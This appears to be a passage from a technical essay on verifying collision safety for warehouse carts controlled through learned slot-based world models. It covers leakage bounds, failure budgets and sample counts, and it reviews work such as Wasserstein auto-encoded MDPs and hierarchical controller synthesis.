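| Images to slots | In every image the proof covers, each cart occupies exactly one slot and stays in it |
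| Slots to cells | Slot values stay in a known range, and each cell corresponds to a known patch of floor |
| Cells to transitions | The list of possible next cells includes every move the learned dynamics can make |
| Separation of slots | The other carts can change a slot by no more than a stated amount |
| Model to real floor | The real carts depart from the model by at most a stated amount, or with at most a stated probability |

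Precision in one part of the proof does not make up for a gap in another. For example, if the encoder leaves out cart 3, no transition table can show cart 3 hitting cart 1. Even perfect slots need calibration, because the identifiability theorems do not determine which slot value corresponds to which position.

Bound propagation is a common tool for verifying the transitions. It passes intervals of inputs through a network layer by layer. If a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. The intervals always contain the true outputs but are often too wide, because they do not record which numbers vary together. For example, simple interval arithmetic puts a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

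### Leakage as a disturbance

A worst-case proof has to hold for every arrangement of the other carts. Let c1 be the clean value of slot 1, which the encoder gives when the other four carts are in a fixed reference arrangement. The actual value is z1 = c1 + e1, where the leakage e1 is at most ℓ. The earlier limit was 20 per cent of a cell, and cells are one metre wide, so ℓ is 0.2 metres.

Suppose the clean value follows the rule next c1 = f(c1), and f enlarges differences by a factor of at most L. A model that applies f to the actual slot value is then wrong by at most

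| next z1 − f(z1) | ≤ (1 + L) ℓ

Leakage in the next image adds ℓ to the disturbance, and leakage in the current image adds Lℓ. With L = 1, the verifier has to allow for a disturbance of 0.4 metres in every direction. A cart that rolls 0.2 metres per step along one axis can end a step in either of two cells without leakage, and in any of nine with it.

The imprecision grows over time. A parked cart may now move to a neighbouring cell at every step, so after ten steps the verifier has to consider positions up to ten cells away. In reality, the leakage shifts the slot by at most 0.2 metres, however long the cart stays parked.

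Engineers can avoid this false drift by building the abstraction on the clean values and treating leakage as an error in the controller's readings. The parked cart then stays in its cell, and the verifier checks the controller's response to every reading within 0.2 metres of the clean value. Hunt and colleagues treat position error the same way in their safety guard. ℓ has to be a true maximum either way.

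### Leakage as part of a failure budget

A probabilistic proof can instead tolerate rare encoding failures. A failure here means that a slot describes the wrong cart or differs from its clean value by more than ℓ. The proof then gives

P(collision) ≤ (bound computed on the abstraction) + P(at least one encoding failure)

By the union bound, which also justified adding the probabilities for pairs of carts, the last term is at most the sum of the failure probabilities over all slots and steps. With five slots, 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.05 for encoding failures, each slot may fail at each step with probability

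0.05 / (5 × 1,000) = 10^−5

To show this by testing, engineers need enough trials that a worse encoder would probably have failed at least once. For 95 per cent confidence, (1 − 10^−5)^n must be at most 0.05, which takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 in total.

Each of these trials checks one slot at one step, so checking all five slots in every image reduces the number of images needed to about 60,000. Testing whole runs takes about as many images, since 59 independent runs of 1,000 steps without a failure would also support the 0.05 figure.

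The trials must be independent, which consecutive video frames are not, and they must come from situations the policy encounters. A simulator can produce 300,000 arrangements quickly, but producing them on a real floor at one per minute would take about seven months.

A budget of 0.05 is also very loose. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps last less than two minutes, so this budget allows an encoding failure about every half hour. Reducing the budget to one in a million per run would require 15 billion slot trials.

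Benchmark scores cannot replace such trials. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), for example, evaluates a world model's slots with video versions of FG-ARI and mBO. A slot that fails in one frame out of 10,000 hardly changes these averages, but it fails at ten times the permitted rate, and a run of 1,000 steps would contain half a failure on average.

### A learned finite model with a measured error

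Even with perfect slots, the learned dynamics may be wrong about the real floor. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, measure this kind of error for a learned latent state. Their method starts from a policy that another algorithm has trained:

1. An encoder φ turns every real state into a short string of bits, so the latent model is a finite MDP.
2. A network learns the probability of each next string, given the present string and the action.
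3. A new policy learns to imitate the original one while reading only the bits.
4. A model checker computes the probability of failure in the latent model under the new policy.

The main measure of error is the transition loss L_P, which is the average distance between two distributions over the next bit string, taken over the states and actions that occur under the new policy. For each state and action, one distribution comes from running the real environment and encoding the outcome, and the other is the latent model's prediction. The distance used is the Wasserstein distance. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If any two different strings are one unit apart, this is the share of probability that has to move.

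With a discount factor γ, a failure after t steps counts only γ^t. For discounted failure probabilities, the method gives

average over visited states of | real value − latent value | ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ)

A second bound covers two real states s1 and s2 that share a bit string. The difference between their values is at most

[ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ) ] × ( 1/ξ(s1) + 1/ξ(s2) )

where L_R is the average error in predicted reward and ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. If the policy spends a millionth of its time in one of the states, the bracket is multiplied by more than a million. The bound is therefore weakest in the rarely visited states just before a collision.

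Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The table gives their results for γ = 0.99 and the bound that follows from each transition loss.

| Task | Numbers in the real state | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound on the average gap | Failure probability in the latent model (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
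| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or more gives no information. A useful bound of 0.05 would need a transition loss of about 0.0005, 260 times smaller than the lowest in the table. The latent models may still be fairly good. Their predictions of discounted reward differed from the reward in the real environment by 0.04 to 4.3. If these figures use the reward scale that the theory assumes, the largest possible difference would be 100.

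Part of the transition loss comes from dividing the state into cells. For example, a cart that rolls 0.2 metres per step across one-metre cells enters a new cell in one step out of five, so the best table gives the next cell a probability of 0.2 and the current cell 0.8. The cart's exact position determines whether it crosses, so the table is always partly wrong, and the average loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An abstraction that lists both cells as possible makes no error here.

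The latent models are also small. The largest has 2^14 states, after Delgrange and colleagues reduced it to make verification easier. That is slightly more than the 10^4 joint states of two carts, but five carts would need 34 bits rather than 14.

None of the five tasks uses images, which might require a different measure of reconstruction error, according to the appendix. A harder obstacle is that the theory requires the encoder to preserve labels such as "unsafe" exactly. The method ensures this by computing the labels from the real state and copying them into reserved bits, which make up three of the nine bits in CartPole. If the warehouse had only a camera, the method would first need a collision detector that never errs.

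### From one latent state to five slots

The definition of the transition loss does not depend on a monolithic latent, so the method could in principle cover slots. Suppose each slot has its own table of next cells. In a simulated warehouse without random disturbances, the real next cell of every slot is certain, and the loss of the whole model is at most the sum of the slots' losses:

L_P ≤ L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4 + L_5

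The error thus adds up over slots, much as the error bound of Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues adds up over dimensions. The sum includes leakage, because if leakage pushes a slot into a cell that its table rules out, that slot has the maximum loss of 1 in that step. If there are random disturbances, the sum also requires the disturbances to be independent and the slots to be clean.

To cover about 1,000 steps, γ should be about 0.999. An average error of at most 0.05 then requires a total loss of 5 × 10^−5, or 10^−5 per slot. This is the same figure as in the failure budget, although it comes from a different theorem.

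Measuring such a small loss would take a very long time. A later paper by Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gives the number of simulation steps needed to estimate the loss to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong:

T ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 15,000 steps when ε = 0.01 and 15 billion when ε = 10^−5. Listing possible next cells instead of assigning them probabilities would also reduce the number of steps needed, because a step would count as an error only if the real next cell was missing from the list. About 300,000 trials without an error could then establish an error rate below 10^−5.

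An earlier version of the 2023 method predicted every bit separately. In a four-state example from Delgrange and colleagues, even the best separate predictions put 3/8 of the probability on bit strings that do not represent any state. Their network therefore predicts the bits in sequence, each depending on those before it. For slots, engineers could allow this dependence within each slot but not between slots. If the resulting loss was still high, that would suggest leakage or a missing coupling.

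The 2024 paper comes closest to building a verified model out of learned parts, but its parts are rooms rather than objects. An agent crosses a building with rooms of 20 by 20 cells and moving adversaries. The agent learns one latent model and policy for each of four exit directions and reuses them in every room. A planner chooses the exits using the success probabilities from the latent models. With nine rooms, this takes four learned policies instead of 36.

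The transition losses in the rooms were between 0.48 and 0.78. With nine rooms and one life, the latent model predicted a discounted success probability of 0.138, and simulation gave 0.075. With three lives, the figures were 0.434 and 0.010. Delgrange and colleagues describe the predictions and observations as close, which is hard to reconcile with the three-life results. Without discounting, the agent reached its goal in 55 and 70 per cent of runs in the two nine-room cases, but in only 3 per cent in a building of 49 rooms.

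The paper bounds the loss of the whole building by the loss at the entrances plus a multiple of the average loss in the rooms. The multiplier accounts for the agent entering rooms in different states than it did in training. It contains the largest ratio between the entrance probabilities in the building and those in training, raised to the power of the number of states. With only 400 states and a ratio of 1.1, this factor is about 4 × 10^16.

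Slots would be harder to combine than rooms because the agent is in only one room at a time, while all five carts move at once and react to each other. The loss measured for one slot may not hold if the other carts drive differently.

### When the policy changes

The same difficulty arises whenever the agent keeps learning. As with the delivery robot's shortcut, a new policy can lead the agent to a rarely visited region that the model wrongly rates highly. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) addresses this danger.

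Their remedy is to change the policy in small steps. Each update must keep every action's probability between 2 − C and C times its old value, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. They prove that, under conditions on the losses, such updates also improve the policy in the real environment. On 57 Atari games, the resulting algorithm matched or exceeded strong earlier ones.

This guarantee covers expected reward and does not rule out collisions. However, the same limit on updates also shows how long a failure test stays valid. Over n steps, an update can multiply the probability of any given run by up to C^n. With C = 1.001 and 1,000 steps, an encoding failure rate of 0.05 per run could rise to about 0.14. With C = 1.01, the factor is about 21,000, so engineers would have to repeat the test.

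In the proposal with the forklift example, Delgrange criticises current estimates of abstraction error because they are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored state space. The proposed method would update the estimates as the agent learns. The verifier would mark routes with too little data as uncertified, and the size of the error would limit how far ahead the agent may plan. For unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a world model as a program for a probabilistic model checker, then correct the program using the counterexamples the checker returns.

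Delgrange also wants world models made of reusable parts, with an explicit measure of reliability for every learned representation. A verifier would need this measure for each slot. But the paper is a research agenda, and the parts it suggests are verified local controllers and pieces of programs.

### The state of verification for slot models

Searches of arXiv found no verified abstraction built from slots and no slot encoder with a certified error bound. Such work may exist under other names, but there is little sign of it in surveys of neighbouring fields.

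*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists tools by the kind of network they can handle. The list includes no slot encoders. Only one entry covers transformers, which most slot models use for their dynamics, and the survey marks it as not ready for use on learned policies. Most tools check a single decision, and only three entries cover several time steps.

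Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify several neural agents with memory over many steps. Their environment returns a set of possible next states, which engineers could widen to include a disturbance from leakage. The method requires every component to be piecewise linear or to have a piecewise-linear approximation, so the softmax in Slot Attention would need an approximation with its own error bound. Hosseini et al. also prove that checking properties over unlimited time is undecidable in general.

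For camera images, the most useful idea may be to generate the image from the physical state, the reverse of what an encoder does. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to do this, so a verifier can follow a set of states through the image and the controller to the next set of states. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds inputs for variations such as lighting, so each state corresponds to a set of images.

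Neither method uses slots, and both need people to supply the state variables. But engineers could attach a slot encoder to such a renderer. The combined network would take the ten coordinates of five carts and return five slots. Bound propagation could then compute the leakage bound ℓ, an upper bound on how much slot 1 changes over all positions of carts 2 to 5. The bound would hold for rendered images, but engineers would still have to show that real camera images are close enough to them.

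Robustness certificates are a poorer fit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) certifies that small changes to an image do not alter a classifier's answer, and it works for networks of any size and design. But a cart moving to another cell changes whole patches of pixels, and a slot holds continuous values, not a class.

Other methods work with a single latent vector. *Pixels to Proofs* aims for probabilistic safety from camera images, but it learns the safety score as well as the dynamics, so its definition of "unsafe" is also an approximation. *V-MORALS* (2026) estimates from images which starting states lead to which long-term behaviour, and one of its examples uses a three-dimensional latent state for CartPole. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes conditions under which a barrier certificate learned in a latent space also holds for the real system.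 Under these conditions, encoding a state and then predicting must give nearly the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding. A slot model would have to meet this requirement too, and leakage would make that harder.

### What each view still has to supply

| View | What it already offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Known structure | Scopes, small tables and error bounds for given equations | A bounded link from camera images to the variables |
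| Learned slots | Separate vectors from unlabeled video, with good results on comparing objects | Bounds on assignment and leakage, a small range of slot values, calibration, and a proof that couplings are sparse |
| Supplied objects | Positions in metres and a safety proof for given positions | A bound on missed and misplaced objects, and a model of how the other carts may move |
| Unstructured networks | Strong predictors and some evidence of separate factors | A way to find the factors, a bounded decoder, and evidence that predictions depend on the decoded values |

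For the warehouse, combining known structure with supplied objects leaves the fewest gaps. The engineers know the carts and their controllers, and clear markings on the carts could make detection errors rarer. Programs written by language models could supply the dynamics, although Schwoebel and colleagues note that such a program's answers are exact only relative to the world it describes.

Learned slots would be most valuable where nobody can list the objects in advance, such as in a home or on a street. But measuring leakage and calibrating slots both require engineers to know the objects and control their positions. A simulator helps only with the objects its designers included.
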